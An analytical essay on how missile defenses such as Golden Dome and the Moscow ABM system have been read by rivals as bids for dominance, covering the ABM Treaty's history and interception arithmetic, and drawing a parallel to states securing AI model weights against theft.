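# Missile defense as a precedent for protective measures that rivals read as a bid for dominance

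## How a defense can threaten a rival

Missile defense systems detect and destroy missiles in flight. The United States has worked on them since the early decades of the Cold War, and its larger programs have drawn protests from the states whose missiles they might stop. Interceptors can destroy little besides warheads, yet rival governments have repeatedly called these systems preparation for an attack.

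In a March 1983 speech, President Ronald Reagan proposed building defenses that could stop ballistic missiles before they reached American soil. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reported that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the idea "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union" in the newspaper Pravda. Reagan had anticipated this objection in the speech, conceding that defenses "paired with offensive systems" could look like part of an aggressive policy, according to the text reproduced by the Center for History and New Media.

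China and Russia made the same charge in May 2025 against Golden Dome, the Trump administration's plan to protect the whole United States from missiles of every kind. Their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) described a first attack on a rival's forces, after which air and missile defenses would repel a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". Their earlier joint statements had dealt with missile defense briefly, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026) reports that they complained again in May 2026, when Xi Jinping received Vladimir Putin in Beijing.

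Companies and governments want to protect the most capable AI models from theft, and some writers think a rival state could similarly read strong protection as a bid for dominance. Whether the comparison with missile defense holds depends on why a missile shield frightens rivals.

### A shield that works best after an attack

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have enough nuclear missiles to destroy the other's cities. If A attacked B's cities, B's missiles would survive and B would fire them at A. So A's planners would target the missiles, along with the bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts. Strategists call weapons and attacks of this type counterforce, and they call an attack meant to destroy B's nuclear forces before B can use them a first strike. If B could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage to A, then B has a second-strike capability, and A has no reason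 to attack. When both countries have this capability, neither gains by striking first or by rapidly building up its forces, a condition called strategic stability.

Suppose A builds a modest shield. If B launched everything it had, the shield would stop only a few warheads, so it gives A very little protection against a surprise attack. But suppose A strikes first, destroying most of B's missiles in their silos and cutting off some of the surviving crews from their commanders. B could then retaliate with only a small, disorganized salvo, which the shield might stop. The term "damage limitation" covers both destroying B's weapons on the ground and intercepting the ones it launches, since each reduces the harm B can do to A.

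B's generals can work this out as well as A's can. They have reason to feel threatened even if they don't think A is planning such a war, because in some future crisis they would have to choose between firing early and perhaps losing the ability to fire at all, and A's generals would know it.

China has long feared exactly this sequence from the United States, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability*. Two American political scientists put the case most bluntly. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, agreed with critics that a large Russian or Chinese attack would swamp any shield the United States could plausibly build. They disagreed that this made the shield worthless, or harmless. Its value, they argued, would lie mainly in mopping up after an American first strike, when the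 enemy had few warheads and decoys left. (How good the shield must be depends on how many missiles survive, and that is a matter of arithmetic.)

American strategists had worried about the same combination in Soviet hands. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) listed the hurdles that a retaliating force has to clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses and destroy targets that shelters or evacuation may protect. The number of weapons a country has before a war is therefore a poor measure of deterrence. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even ten thousand Soviet missiles would be no use against an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that a bomber on the ground, even in a very strong shelter,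 would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack directed at it, and that any bombers in the air would then have to get past an alert defense. The attack leaves fewer bombers for the defense to stop, and the defense helps protect the attacker from those that survive, so each makes the other more useful.

This reverses the ordinary meaning of "defensive." As the political scientist Robert Jervis put it, "In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense." His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) classed the reinforcement of missile silos as purely defensive because it does not make a first strike easier. It classed city defenses as offensive, along with highly accurate warheads, because a state that could keep its own population safe would be free to challenge the status quo. Arms controllers therefore pay attention to exactly what a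 system protects. Point defense covers a small target such as a silo and helps a deterrent survive, while area defense covers cities or a whole country and can weaken the other side's deterrent.

Some American analysts even relied on the rival to see missile defense as a threat. In *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence*, Stewart (1967) argued that deterrence required the enemy to believe the United States was both able and willing to strike first, and that the enemy would judge its willingness partly by its missile defenses and civil defense. On this view, the Soviets would have been right to be alarmed by an American missile defense, because it was meant to show that willingness.

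The rival's fear is not always justified. The example of A and B assumes a first strike that destroys nearly all of the other side's weapons, and no country has ever attempted one. Lieber and Press ran a computer model of a surprise American attack on the Russia of 2006 and found a good chance of destroying every bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile, though they added that a real attack would involve many uncertainties. Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, objected that the argument relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces. If a large part of those forces would survive, a modest shield adds little to the attacker's chances, and the rival's alarm is excessive.

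### Why good intentions do not settle the matter

A state with missile defenses usually replies that it doesn't intend to attack anyone. This is often true, but it reassures rivals less than one would expect.

A defense can threaten a rival because of the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Jervis contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows and hinder only burglars. States seldom have such options. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut their trade. The ships could do this to Japan even if British ministers sincerely wished it no harm.

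In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether observers can tell the two apart. Where they can, a peaceful state can arm itself in a way that shows it is peaceful. Fortifications come closest to this ideal because a fort cannot occupy anybody's land. But even forts can threaten other countries, since fortifying its western border would leave Germany freer to act in the east. Jervis cites Churchill's report that the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once the border was fortified and France could no longer enter, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies.

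Assurances are weaker still over time. Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to a peaceful course, whereas a defense program can outlast the government that began it. A rival therefore has to plan for what the system could do later, under different leaders. President Dmitry Medvedev of Russia made this argument about NATO's planned missile defenses in Europe in an address that the Arms Control Association dates to November 23, 2011. He complained that Western governments kept repeating that the plans were not directed against Russia. He said he would not join a program that could weaken Russia's deterrent "in some 6 to 8 years' time", in the wording of the Atlantic Council's *Russian President Dmitry Medvedev delivers statement on Russia*. Russia wanted legally binding assurances that NATO would not use the interceptors against its strategic missiles.

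The same reasoning leads to a stranger result, that a shield can do its damage without ever working. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, see no prospect of an effective defense against long-range missiles for the foreseeable future. They still expect Golden Dome to prompt rivals to add warheads and to build weapons that evade or attack the defense, because rivals respond to the program's ambition and its budget as well as to its present abilities. (They also note that the order behind Golden Dome calls for means of destroying missiles before launch, so it is not a pure shield to begin with.)

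Critics of such programs usually conclude that a state should stop building once it has enough. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) defines enough as a force that can survive any attack and inflict unacceptable retaliation, and treats anything further as a signal of offensive intent. This advice is sensible if a state can be sure of its rival's restraint, but less obviously so otherwise. There is also reason to discount what rivals say, because protesting is easy and a government that already wants more missiles can use a foreign defense to justify them. What it builds in response, and how much it spends, is better evidence of fear than its public statements.

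### Model weights and the AI lead

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is stored mostly as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which contain its abilities. Developers produce the weights by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them using enormous amounts of text and other data until the model performs well.

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning the structure of calculations that use the weights, and enough chips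 to run the model. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

A thief who has a model's weights has a copy as capable as the original and can run it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. The owner still has its own file, so it may not notice the theft, and it cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had irreversibly leaked. The practical limit is hardware, because a state short of chips can run the stolen model only on a small scale.

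A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence when it is made. A lead is the time a rival needs to match the best model of the state or company in front. If an American company finishes a model in January and a Chinese company produces its equal in October, the lead was nine months. A theft in February would have cut the lead on that model to one month, but the stolen file would not have contained the American company's next model or everything its staff knew about training one.

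Protection against theft stops outsiders from copying an AI model's weights but does nothing to keep the owner's project running. Protection against sabotage takes away outsiders' ability to corrupt or halt the project, and a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would base deterrence between states on that ability.

### What the parallel requires

Securing AI model weights against theft may remove a rival's power to catch up, much as a missile shield may remove its power to retaliate. The comparison is strongest if the weights would otherwise be easy to steal. In that case, everyone knows that any lead will be brief, so the rival can wait, and the leader cannot plan around an advantage it could suddenly lose. Once the leader secures its weights, the lead lasts, which gives it time to gain something harder to reverse, such as better weapons or faster AI research that extends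 the lead further. Securing the weights does not itself produce these gains, just as an interceptor does not itself destroy cities.

Jervis's analysis shows why it may not be enough to dismiss a rival's objection to a defense as a burglar's complaint about window bars. When a state becomes invulnerable by being more powerful than the others, he wrote, "its security provides a base from which it can exploit others", and those others will arm. A state with a lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI might pose that danger, while a householder with barred windows does not.

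The parallel with missile defense holds only if all of the following are true. If any of them is false, a rival loses little when the owner secures the model weights.

1. **The rival believes the lead is decisive.** Every nuclear state understands what it would mean to lose the power to retaliate. The worth of a few months' advantage in AI is much less clear. It could allow the leader to disarm or coerce others, or it could amount to better products for a while. For the rival's behavior, what matters is the opinion of its leaders, right or wrong.

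2. **Theft is an important way to catch up.** A rival can also train its own models. It can practice distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and requires access to the answers but not the weights. And it can acquire algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, from people and documents. RAND noted that an architecture is small enough to leave the building in an engineer's head. The more a rival can achieve by these routes, the less it needs the file.

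3. **Protection would work.** It would have to work against a determined state, the top of the five-level scale on which RAND grades the security of weights. A company that keeps out criminals but not a foreign intelligence service has left the rival where it was. Still, if Lamb and Grego are right about missile defense, a well-funded plan to reach that level could alarm a rival years before anyone reached it.

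## Why the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses

In the 1960s the United States responded to a Soviet missile shield by arming against it before the Soviets could use it. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred both from defending their whole territory and stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. American officials justified the treaty by arguing that a shield drives the other side to build more missiles. The history supports that argument only in part, and both governments had other reasons to sign.

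### The American reaction to the Moscow system

Late in 1966 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, described Soviet defenses to President Lyndon Johnson in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He counted six complexes under active construction around Moscow, each with 16 launchers for a large, slow interceptor that the Americans called Galosh. He thought all 96 launchers could be ready by 1970 or 1971. American intelligence expected the system to do well against a small attack and to fail against a very heavy one. The agencies disagreed about whether a second network, nicknamed Tallinn, was meant to shoot down bombers, missiles or both.

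McNamara told President Johnson that American planners had to assume the Soviets would have some kind of defense around their major cities by the early 1970s. Over five or six years, the Pentagon had already spent about $1.2 billion on penetration aids, devices that help warheads get past a defense. A year earlier, partly as a hedge against a full-scale Soviet shield, McNamara had also sped up work on Poseidon, a new submarine missile, and proposed producing Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads that could each strike a different target. Such warheads, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), make defense much harder because every missile launched becomes several targets.

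McNamara worried most about a Soviet first strike backed by missile defenses. He calculated that if the Soviets built accurate MIRVs and interceptors as fast as they could, only 90 of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack in 1974. Such a buildup went well beyond what the intelligence agencies expected, and the American missile submarines would have survived anyway.

The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, meanwhile planned to destroy the Soviet missile defenses. By early 1968 it had assigned more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of the force, to Soviet anti-missile sites, according to a declassified command history described in Unredacted's *Missile Defenses Then and Now*. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff had advised in 1966 that a very small number of missiles using decoys and chaff, which confuses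 radar, could probably overwhelm the Moscow system, but the planners did not trust decoys enough to assign those Minutemen to other targets. It later emerged that the system could handle only six or seven incoming missiles. As late as 1991, American war plans aimed 69 nuclear warheads at a single radar near Moscow.

The American reaction was therefore out of proportion to what the shield could do. It also left the people the shield was meant to protect worse off, because much of the extra firepower would have landed on the outskirts of their city.

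### McNamara's action-reaction argument

The American military also wanted a missile defense. Its design, Nike-X, combined a long-range interceptor called Spartan, which would strike warheads above the atmosphere, with a short-range one called Sprint, which would target those that Spartan missed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended building it, and in 1966 Congress approved about $168 million for production, money that McNamara had not requested. McNamara advised Johnson not to use Nike-X to defend cities against the Soviet Union.

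McNamara relied on America's second-strike capability, which he called assured destruction, to deter a Soviet attack. He believed that Soviet leaders wanted the same ability for the same reason, so they would judge an American shield by what their own forces could still do after an American first strike. Their retaliation would kill about 80 million Americans if there were no shield and 5 million if there were a heavy one. McNamara concluded that the Soviets would have "no alternative" but to add weapons until they could again inflict unacceptable damage. Both countries would then have spent a fortune without becoming safer.

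The estimates he gave Johnson were for an all-out war in 1976. In the last two rows, the Soviet Union responds to the smaller defense with 200 mobile missiles and to the larger with 650.

| American defense | Americans killed if the Soviets strike first (millions) | Americans killed if the United States strikes first (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 |
| 25 cities, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 |
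| 50 cities, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 |
| 25 cities, Soviet response | 90 | 75 |
| 50 cities, Soviet response | 75 | 70 |

Both defenses would also have covered the rest of the country more thinly with Spartan interceptors. McNamara estimated that they would cost about $10 billion and $19 billion, but warned that a defense against the Soviet Union would actually cost about $40 billion over ten years, because every city left out would demand protection.

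McNamara's figures only partly support the claim that offense is cheaper than defense, which is how people often summarize this argument. If Soviet leaders thought the threat of killing 22 million Americans was enough to deter an attack, they could offset each $4 of American defense spending with $1 of their own. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. So a response was cheap only if Moscow would settle for a relatively small deterrent. McNamara relied on Soviet determination to respond, which he called a "virtual certainty" without offering much evidence from the Soviet side.

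The United States had just behaved exactly as he said the Soviets would, which was better evidence for his argument. He also noted that the Soviets had outspent the Americans on bomber defenses for more than a decade, and that the Strategic Air Command still expected about 85 percent of its bombers to get through.

### Glassboro, June 1967

Johnson put off deployment and asked Moscow for talks. On June 23, 1967, he pressed the matter in person with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* later summarized what the two sides said about arms.

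Johnson hoped to announce that day that talks on ABM systems would take place. Kosygin answered that these systems were not the root of the world's tensions, which came much more from developing offensive weapons "beyond reason." At lunch Johnson had McNamara make the case for limiting both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin seems to have heard a proposal only about defenses, and said he would agree if the Americans considered the whole arms race together. He also complained of the "commercial approach" in a recent speech by McNamara, which had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. In the afternoon Johnson tried again, assuring Kosygin that the United States had offensive weapons in mind as well. Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by the speech.

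McNamara saw the relative cost as a reason to give up on missile defenses, but Kosygin apparently took it as an argument for buying more weapons of mass killing. According to Unredacted, the Soviets at the time considered missile defense "moral" and nuclear offense "immoral." At lunch, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave what Time's *Foreign Relations* called the standard answer, that the Soviets needed an ABM network to protect against American missiles.

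In *Robert S. McNamara, Arms Control Hero*, Krepon quotes McNamara as telling Kosygin at Glassboro that the proper response to a Soviet defense was "to expand our offensive force." Read's summary contains nothing so blunt, although the remark would have fairly described American policy.

Kosygin also had a practical reason to resist. *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967) lists 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 submarine-based launchers in the American force. Krepon puts the Soviet total at fewer than 900 launchers able to reach the United States. A ban on defenses alone would have left the Soviets behind in missiles and taken away the one field in which they were ahead. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin refused to discuss "defensive systems only" when Johnson asked again on June 25. He also said he saw little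 prospect for disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

But the Soviet government had not made up its mind. In an American memorandum from that August, released by the National Security Archive (1967), a Soviet diplomat described a long debate in Moscow in which opponents of an agreement, evidently military men, raised technical points that diplomats could not answer. The diplomat thought Johnson should have let McNamara speak to Kosygin privately. The lunch ended before McNamara could finish his presentation.

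### The San Francisco speech

Less than six weeks after the Glassboro summit, McNamara had drafted a speech announcing an American missile defense, according to *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (Rostow, 1967). McNamara delivered the speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967.

McNamara spent most of the speech arguing against the kind of deployment he announced at the end. He said a country has to plan for the "worst plausible case." He doubted that the Soviets were seeking a first-strike capability, but called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, since the United States would keep up its retaliatory forces whatever they intended. In a passage quoted in the University of Toronto Libraries' *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, he said the Soviets would likewise be "strongly motivated" to add enough offensive weapons to cancel out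 a heavy American ABM system. He called this the action-reaction phenomenon. He then announced a thin system, costing about $5 billion, to defend against a Chinese attack that might become possible in the mid-1970s.

Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, called the speech the most puzzling event in the whole affair. He had been a deputy assistant secretary under McNamara, and he looked for the explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics. The pressure to deploy was certainly strong, since the Chiefs wanted a shield, Congress had already paid for part of one, and the Soviets were building theirs. But the contradiction is smaller than it looks, because McNamara had already recommended a light deployment in his 1966 memorandum. It would defend against China, accidental launches and nuclear blackmail, and would also protect some Minuteman silos. He objected to defending cities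 against a full Soviet attack.

This distinction was hard for the Soviets to see. Krepon points out that the thin system, named Sentinel, was to have 672 interceptors, and that China would not test a missile able to reach the United States for another thirteen years. To the Soviets, who had about 900 launchers, Sentinel looked well suited to stopping whatever missiles survived an American first strike. McNamara estimated that a light system in 1974 would cut American deaths from Soviet retaliation only from 80 million to 65 million, which suggests that the Soviets had less to fear than they thought. But Soviet planners did not have his estimates, and he had himself warned Johnson that any shield against the Soviet Union would create pressure for a bigger one.

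Some Americans valued missile defense mainly as something to trade away. "We were missing a card. This is it," a RAND Corporation expert said in Time's *Defense the Missing Card*.

### From Safeguard to the treaty

The talks were delayed for two more years, first because the Soviets tied them to Vietnam and the Middle East and then because Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. They opened in Helsinki in November 1969 as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. By then President Richard Nixon had renamed the American system Safeguard and made protecting missile silos its first priority, and the Senate had preserved the program by a single vote.

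Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, did not yet support a ban on missile defenses. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes a secret memorandum from May 1969 in which Kissinger told Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest" because it would help the Soviets retaliate after an American first strike. He worried that a president facing a stronger Soviet retaliatory force might lose his resolve in a crisis. Rivals suspect this kind of reasoning behind a missile shield. The memorandum does not show that Nixon was planning an attack, but it does show that Soviet fears of how an American government might use a shield were not simply paranoid.

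Three years later, at a briefing for Congress on June 15, 1972, Kissinger defended the treaty, saying that limiting defenses "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems." If both countries built nationwide defenses, each would need more missiles and more MIRVs to get through the other's, and then more interceptors to stop the warheads the other had added.

Burr's documents suggest that events changed Kissinger's position more than the argument did. In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each side to defending its capital, possibly expecting a refusal that would help them persuade Congress to fund Safeguard. The Soviets were interested, and the White House spent the next year trying to withdraw the offer in favor of several American sites around missile fields. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for these sites. Two of his staff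 had told him that, against the worst threat expected in 1979, four of them would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defense at all.

Congress was becoming less willing to fund missile defense. In June 1972, Nixon said there "wouldn't be a prayer" of getting another ABM site through Congress without the agreement, and added, "So, we're not really giving anything away over there." His remarks were recorded on a White House tape and appear in the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*.

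### What the two sides agreed

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Its central rule, in the first article, forbade each country to defend its whole territory with ABM systems or to build a "base" for such a defense. The text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, allowed each side to defend its capital and one field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not form a regional shield.

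Defending a missile field made strategic sense because it protected the power to retaliate. It was harder to justify defending a capital under the theory, but the Soviets already had a system around Moscow and were not going to dismantle it. In 1974 a protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviets kept their Moscow system, and the Americans kept a site defending a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, though Congress soon shut that site down.

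Many of the remaining rules were meant to keep a country from expanding its defenses later. Neither side could develop or test ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, or give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles. Each country had to place new early-warning radars along the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that they would be of little use for guiding interceptors in the interior. The State Department (1972) explained that the ban on a "base" for a nationwide defense covered powerful radars even if a government had built them for another purpose. A country that already had such radars could have added interceptors later.

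Each side verified the other's compliance by its own means, such as satellite photographs, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide its own activities. A joint commission handled complaints. Either country could leave the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

### What the treaty stopped

The most visible result was in Montana, where the United States had to abandon a half-built ABM complex at Malmstrom Air Force Base. The Nixon administration had once planned twelve Safeguard sites, but neither country built a nationwide shield. Both countries complied reasonably well at first. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), the Americans often questioned Soviet conduct, but mostly in gray areas that the two sides settled through further agreed statements.

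The treaty's contribution to this restraint is less certain. Nixon thought Congress would have stopped further American sites anyway. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had already scaled back their plans for Moscow, probably because they recognized that a determined attacker could saturate the system or exhaust its interceptors. The treaty may mostly have made permanent a decision that both countries were already moving toward. That was still useful, because neither side had to plan for the other changing its mind.

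The ABM Treaty did not stop the growth of offensive forces, although Kissinger's argument had implied that this growth would slow. An Interim Agreement signed the same day limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads per missile, and both countries went on to add MIRVs. The United States could have stopped deploying MIRVs in 1972 if the Moscow shield had been its only reason for them, but it had others. Krepon writes that McNamara had used MIRVs to hold off Air Force demands for thousands more missiles, that they were also an answer to the Soviet missile buildup, and that the Joint Chiefs refused to limit them. The Soviet buildup does not fit a simple action-reaction pattern either, because it was already speeding up in 1966, before the United States had decided to build any shield.

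Defenders of the treaty can reply that both arsenals would have grown even more if each side had faced missile defenses. Nobody can test this, though the 650 extra missiles in McNamara's estimate give some idea of the possible scale. Krepon also credits the treaty with helping to enable deep cuts in offensive forces two decades later.

Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department at the talks, thought the United States had agreed to limit its missile defenses for too little in return. He regarded the ABM Treaty itself as a small improvement, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, but he wanted a single permanent agreement that traded limits on Safeguard for cuts in the largest Soviet missiles. He argued that once Congress believed the arms race was over, it would stop funding the weapons that gave the Soviets a reason to bargain. By 1975 the Soviets had deployed the SS-18,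 a heavy missile able to destroy Minuteman silos. Nitze feared that an American president who knew this would have to back down in a crisis.

Nitze was right that the offensive agreement left the most threatening missiles in place. Kissinger's own office predicted in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that critics would complain that "nothing has been done to reduce the offensive threats." But a better bargain may not have been available. Safeguard gave the United States little leverage if Congress was about to cancel it, and MIRVs, in which the United States was ahead, gave it more leverage. Nitze had once favored banning MIRVs, but by March 1970 he was telling Nixon that the United States needed them.

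### Why Moscow signed

McNamara's admirers say that he taught the Soviets his theory, and there is some evidence for this. At the first round of talks, in 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, worried aloud that ABM systems were destabilizing. In late 1971 the Soviet side proposed an explicit ban on defending national territory. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told Kissinger that this was "evidence" that Moscow accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence."

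Nitze did not believe it, and complained that American analysts assumed Soviet leaders saw war as Americans did. He thought the Soviets would keep Moscow's light defense while working hard on technology for a thick one over the rest of the country. In December 1971 one of their negotiators, Aleksander Shchukin, did ask why the treaty should prohibit new components that did the same job better or more cheaply, although he agreed that nobody should use them to defend a whole territory. The Soviets also never offered to give up the Moscow system. Nixon and Smith thought they wanted it partly against China, while Nitze thought its main purpose was to protect the high command.

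Cost and fear of American technology explain the Soviet position at least as well as McNamara's theory does. Soviet engineers had built a system that a few missiles could overwhelm, and McNamara estimated that extending it to the major cities would have cost $20 billion to $25 billion. The Americans were working on better radars and faster interceptors, and Krepon believes that the size of the planned American system helped persuade the Kremlin to accept strict limits. Kissinger recalled that the Soviets were "dying to get the agreement." If Soviet leaders considered their own system a poor investment and suspected that the American one might work better, they had good reason to ban both, whatever they thought about mutual deterrence.

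## Whether a partial missile defense is worse than none

The ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors at a site, which could do little against the thousands of warheads the United States and the Soviet Union had between them. But a small defense can matter a great deal against the few warheads a country has left after a first strike against it, so critics often argue that a partial defense is worse than none.

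### The interception calculation

Suppose a state has *N* warheads. A rival's first strike destroys a fraction *k* of them, and the rival's defense can stop *I* warheads. If the state retaliates, the number that reach the rival is

(1 − *k*)*N* − *I*

or zero, if that comes out negative. If the state attacks first, it still has its whole force, so *N* − *I* warheads arrive.

Suppose a state has 300 warheads, and its rival has a first strike that can destroy 90 percent of them and a defense that can stop 25. If the state attacks first, 275 warheads arrive. If it retaliates after the rival's strike, it has 30 left and 5 arrive. The defense stops 25 warheads in both cases, but that is 8 percent of the intact force and 83 percent of the damaged one.

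Other values of *k* and *I* give these numbers of arriving warheads:

| Share of the 300 warheads destroyed | No defense | Defense stops 25 | Defense stops 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the state attacks first) | 300 | 275 | 200 |
| 50% | 150 | 125 | 50 |
| 80% | 60 | 35 | 0 |
| 90% | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 95% | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The first strike accounts for most of the reduction in retaliation. Changing *k* by ten percentage points changes the number of surviving warheads by 30, which is more than the smaller shield can stop. Planners also know less about *k* than about any other number in the calculation.

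A limited missile defense threatens small nuclear arsenals before large ones. Against a defense that could stop 25 warheads, a state with 3,000 warheads that lost 90 percent of them in a first strike could still land 275 in retaliation, while a state with 200 that suffered the same losses could land none. Fetter (1994), in *Strategic Defenses*, pointed out that Britain and France each planned to keep only one or two missile submarines on patrol. If Russia built even a limited nationwide defense, Britain and France would have to expand their forces greatly or rely on the United States. Fetter also concluded that limited defenses and further disarmament were incompatible. If the United States and Russia each cut their arsenals to 500 warheads, a limited defense might stop all the warheads either side could fire in retaliation.

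If its new warheads are as vulnerable as the old ones, the state with 300 needs 250 more to land 30 again, as it could before the shield, because only one in ten survives a first strike. (The general formula is *I* divided by 1 − *k*.) If it puts the new warheads where an attacker cannot find them, such as on submarines at sea, it needs only 25. Instead of buying warheads, it could hide its existing ones better, since cutting the share destroyed from 90 percent to about 82 percent would have the same effect. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), three analysts at RAND, reached a similar conclusion about nuclear forces in general. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, they found that the types of weapons and how a country bases them matter more for stability than their total number.

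A cheaper but more dangerous response is for the state to plan to fire on warning, before the attacker's warheads land. This would save most of its force but could turn a false alarm into a nuclear war. Glaser and Fetter thought, in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2001), that Russia might respond to even a limited American defense by keeping more missiles ready to launch.

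### When interceptors miss

Interceptors often miss. If each one has a probability *p* of destroying its target, and the defender fires *n* at the same warhead, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three interceptors that each work 54 percent of the time therefore have about a 90 percent chance of destroying the warhead.

Suppose the rival has 75 of these mediocre interceptors instead of 25 perfect ones. Against 30 retaliating warheads, it can fire two or three interceptors at each, and about 5 warheads get through, just as before. Against all 300 warheads, it can fire at only 75 and stops about 40. An unreliable shield is therefore not necessarily harmless, because its owner can compensate with more interceptors.

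This assumes that misses are independent. If the interceptors share a flaw, such as a radar that cannot recognize decoys, three shots may be no better than one. If each of the 30 warheads travels with four decoys that the defense cannot tell apart from it, even 25 perfect interceptors, aimed at random among the 150 objects, would stop only about 5 warheads, and about 25 would arrive. Good decoys would help the retaliating state almost as much as 250 new warheads.

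The calculation also treats *I* as fixed, but Fetter showed that it can grow with the size of the attack. He considered a defense with two layers, each 90 percent effective, meant to stop 99 of 100 warheads launched by, say, an insane submarine commander. The first layer stops 90 warheads and the second stops 9 of the remaining 10. Against a retaliation of 600 warheads, each layer can engage a different 100 and stop 90, for a total of 180. If each layer achieves its 90 percent by firing three mediocre interceptors at every warhead, the defender can instead fire each interceptor at a different warhead and stop as many as 320.

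Fetter then estimated what would happen if the United States and Russia each had such a system, with about 1,000 interceptors in orbit and 500 on the ground. Each column is labeled with the country that retaliates after a first strike.

| Warheads remaining | Russia, everyday alert | Russia, crisis alert | United States, everyday alert | United States, crisis alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
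| After the first strike | 800 | 1,600 | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| After the interceptors in orbit | 260 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,300 |
| After the interceptors on the ground | 30 | 540 | 130 | 900 |

If Russia had time to send its submarines to sea and ready its bombers, 540 of its warheads would arrive instead of 30. Even the 30 could kill 5 to 10 million Americans if Russia aimed them at the most crowded cities. These estimates depend on each layer being 90 percent effective, which Fetter called highly ambitious.

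Glaser and Fetter applied the same reasoning to the Russia of 2001. It had more than 6,000 deployed warheads, but a surprise attack while its forces were at everyday alert levels might leave about 150. (One of their sources for this estimate was Dean Wilkening's *Ballistic-Missile Defence and Strategic Stability*, which tried to calculate what level of defense might upset stability.) The Clinton administration had proposed 100 to 250 interceptors. If all 250 worked perfectly, they could stop all the surviving warheads but only about 4 percent of the full force. Glaser and Fetter thought a surprise attack extremely unlikely, but noted that the United States judges its own forces by the same scenario.

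### Why both sides might fear waiting

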